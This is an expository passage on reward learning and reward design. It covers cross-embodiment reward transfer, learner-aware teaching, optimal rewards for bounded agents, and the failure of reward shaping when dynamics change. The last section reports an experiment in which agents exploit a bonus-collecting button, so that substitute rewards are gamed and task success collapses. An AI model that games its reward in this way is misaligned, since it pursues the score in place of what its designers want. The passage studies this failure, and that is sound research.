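Whether the robot should make the trip depends on what the penalty in the person's reward represents. If the person dislikes walking, the robot should go, because it spares them the effort. If they dislike waiting, 30 seconds is too long, and the robot should leave the job to them. We can't tell which they dislike from their own trips, because they walk and wait for the same number of seconds. So even if a reward describes the demonstrator's own trips perfectly, someone still has to decide which of its terms apply to the robot.

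A reward for the demonstrator's actions may not apply to a learner with a different body. A wheeled robot with no elbow can't be rewarded for bending one, but a reward for a full cup on the table still makes sense. *XIRL* (2021) recovers a reward from demonstrators with several kinds of body and uses it to train learners with new kinds. Its rewards worked significantly better for the new bodies than those of other reward-learning methods. This supports rewarding progress on the task instead of particular movements, but the recovered reward still has to increase when a different body makes progress.

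Matching progress across bodies is difficult. *BATCH* (2026) notes that people and robots doing the same task can differ in speed, timing, available actions and appearance, and argues that training should first pair up the corresponding behaviour. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a model trained with human recordings scored 25% on a table-clearing task, while one trained with recordings from the target robot scored 65%. Data from a different robot also did worse than the target robot's own data. These models imitate actions directly, so the result shows how much performance is lost when a copied policy moves to a different body, and transferring a good reward might lose less.

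### A learner with its own constraints

A learner may also be unable or unwilling to go where the demonstrator goes. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid with stars worth 1 and plus signs worth 0.9. The best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But the stars are close to green cells, and the learner is allowed to spend at most 10% of its time near those.

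This learner matches the demonstrator's feature expectations as closely as its constraint allows. Ignoring travel, the demonstrator spends all its time at stars and none at plus signs, which we can write as (1, 0). The closest the learner can get is (0.1, 0), with a tenth of its time at a star and the rest at neither, for a reward of 0.1 per step. It could have achieved (0.1, 0.9), worth 0.91 per step, but going to the plus signs would make the match worse because the demonstrator never went there.

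A learner that knew the demonstrator's reward could maximise it within the constraint and get 0.91. But it has to infer the reward, and a demonstrator who always stands at a star provides no evidence about plus signs. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore change the demonstrations. Their teacher looks for ones that will lead the constrained learner to the highest true reward, which here means going to the plus signs.

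The experiments used ten random grids and maximum-causal-entropy learners that were penalized for breaking their constraints. A learner that avoided cells close to the stars got an average reward of 0.01 after ordinary expert demonstrations and 7.20 after adapted ones. The most constrained learner went from 0.00 to 1.30. A learner with no constraints got about 8 with either kind of demonstration. In another test, the teacher didn't know the constraints but could watch what the learner did after each demonstration. This teacher soon did almost as well as one that knew the constraints.

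Demonstrations adapted for one learner can mislead others. An unconstrained learner that took them for expert behaviour would conclude that plus signs are worth more than stars. Engineers who reuse these demonstrations therefore need to know which learner they were adapted for.

### A learner that can't plan well enough

So far, the learner could in principle find the best policy for whatever reward it had. Real learners have limited time, memory and foresight, and some do better by the designer's standard when they pursue something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward for a learner $A$ as

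$$r^{*}_A = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big] ,$$

where $h$ is everything that happens when $A$ learns from reward $r$ in an environment drawn at random, and $F$ is the designer's score for that history. If the aim is to serve a demonstrator, $F$ would be the total of the demonstrator's reward. The best training reward depends on the learner as well as the goal.

In one simulation, an agent scored a point for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Food was in one corner and water in another. Drinking earned no points, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards on an agent that learned by trial and error for 75,000 steps, and many did better than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The learning algorithm would eventually find the best policy with the designer's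 reward, but 75,000 steps weren't enough. The small extra penalty for thirst helped the agent discover sooner that drinking was useful. A much larger penalty made it spend too much time on water.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) studied several kinds of limitations in agents. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when they were in the same cell, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked. But it learned a model of its surroundings and could use it to plan far ahead.

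| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Trained on the designer's reward (1 per worm) | 0.009 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Can keep track of where worms may be, trained on the designer's reward | 115.3 |

With the designer's reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. It probably kept returning to the place where it had found its first worm, although no new worm could appear there until it had eaten one elsewhere. Its model treated untried actions as having no effect, so it predicted no other source of food.

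The best reward found was

$$r = 0.147\,[\text{has just eaten}] + 0.989\,\Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big) ,$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after 4 steps earns 0.74, and repeating it after 20 steps earns 0.94. The difference of 0.20 is larger than the 0.147 for eating a worm, so the bird keeps touring the corridors and comes across worms on the way. As a description of what the designer wanted, this reward is badly wrong, since it values variety above food. As a training reward for this bird, it is thousands of times better than the true one.

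The advantage disappears for more capable learners. When the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a few steps ahead, a reward other than the designer's helped at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan 8 steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, the designer's reward was optimal. The last row of the table shows that a better memory can help more than a better reward.

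To find such a reward, engineers still need the demonstrator's reward to score the candidates. If they score with a recovered reward, the search will favour training rewards that exploit errors in that reward. The search can also take a lot of compute, since each candidate requires training at least one agent. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) continues this approach by training a model to propose rewards and scoring each proposal by how well the resulting policy does on validation tasks.

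### Fast training against safe transfer

A reward that makes learning easy in one environment can make learning fail in another. Suppose a learner on a ring road can reach home by going 5 steps left, over a bridge, or 8 steps right. Arriving gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so being $k$ steps from home is worth $0.9^{k-1}$. A learner that looks only one step ahead sees no reward in either direction.

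Shaping the reward with these values as the potential solves the problem. A step to the left now earns $0.9\times0.729-0.656=0$, and a step to the right earns $0.9\times0.590-0.656=-0.12$. The learner goes left immediately and keeps going until it gets home.

Then the bridge, the last step of the route, closes. Shaping that uses the actual next state doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics, so a learner that can plan the whole route turns right. The short-sighted learner still goes left and reaches the closed bridge, where it loses 0.1 by waiting and 0.19 by turning back, so it stays there. The shaping guarantee applies to learners that find the optimal policy, but the learners that most need shaping are the least likely to find it.

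*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a teacher who knows the optimal policy and designs rewards that speed up learning while keeping that policy optimal. In one version, the teacher keeps adjusting the reward to suit the learner's current policy. That makes sense for training, but the reward then depends on one learner at one stage, and designing a reward for a new environment requires knowing the optimal policy there.

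Rewarding a learner frequently can change what it learns, even in the original environment. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compared several rewards for training transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Rewarding the final outcome produced behaviour closest to optimal planning, while rewarding immediate progress produced behaviour closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. A survey of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that many methods that learn or search for training rewards come with no proof that the optimal policy stays the same.

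Rewards found by search sometimes transfer to a new environment. Sorg and colleagues optimised a reward for a learner acting as a bird in a grid with a dark room, then used it in a second grid with a strong fan. The learner collected 0.078 worms per step in the second grid with this reward, compared with 0.081 with a reward optimised there and 0.034 with the designer's reward. But the two grids were alike in most ways, and the learner had the same limitations in both.

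Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested transfer to a new task and to a new action. The study used a search on simple puzzles to choose bonuses for four kinds of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, putting it down, and opening or closing a door. Agents received these bonuses on top of the reward for solving the puzzle. On a puzzle the search had never used, agents did better with the selected bonuses than with the puzzle's reward alone. But only 4 of 20 training runs with the bonuses solved it reliably, while a hand-designed reward that recognised the right key and door succeeded in all 20.

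The new action was a button that let the agent collect its accumulated bonus without doing anything useful. Adding the button to one of the puzzles used in the search cut the average success rate during training from 83% to 14%, lower than with the puzzle's reward alone. The search had selected the bonuses for their results on the same puzzle without the button. Metoyer could detect the failure because the experiment scored agents on solving the puzzle, not on the bonuses they collected. Engineers who train on a substitute reward need the demonstrator's reward to detect such failures, and they have to check again whenever the environment changes.
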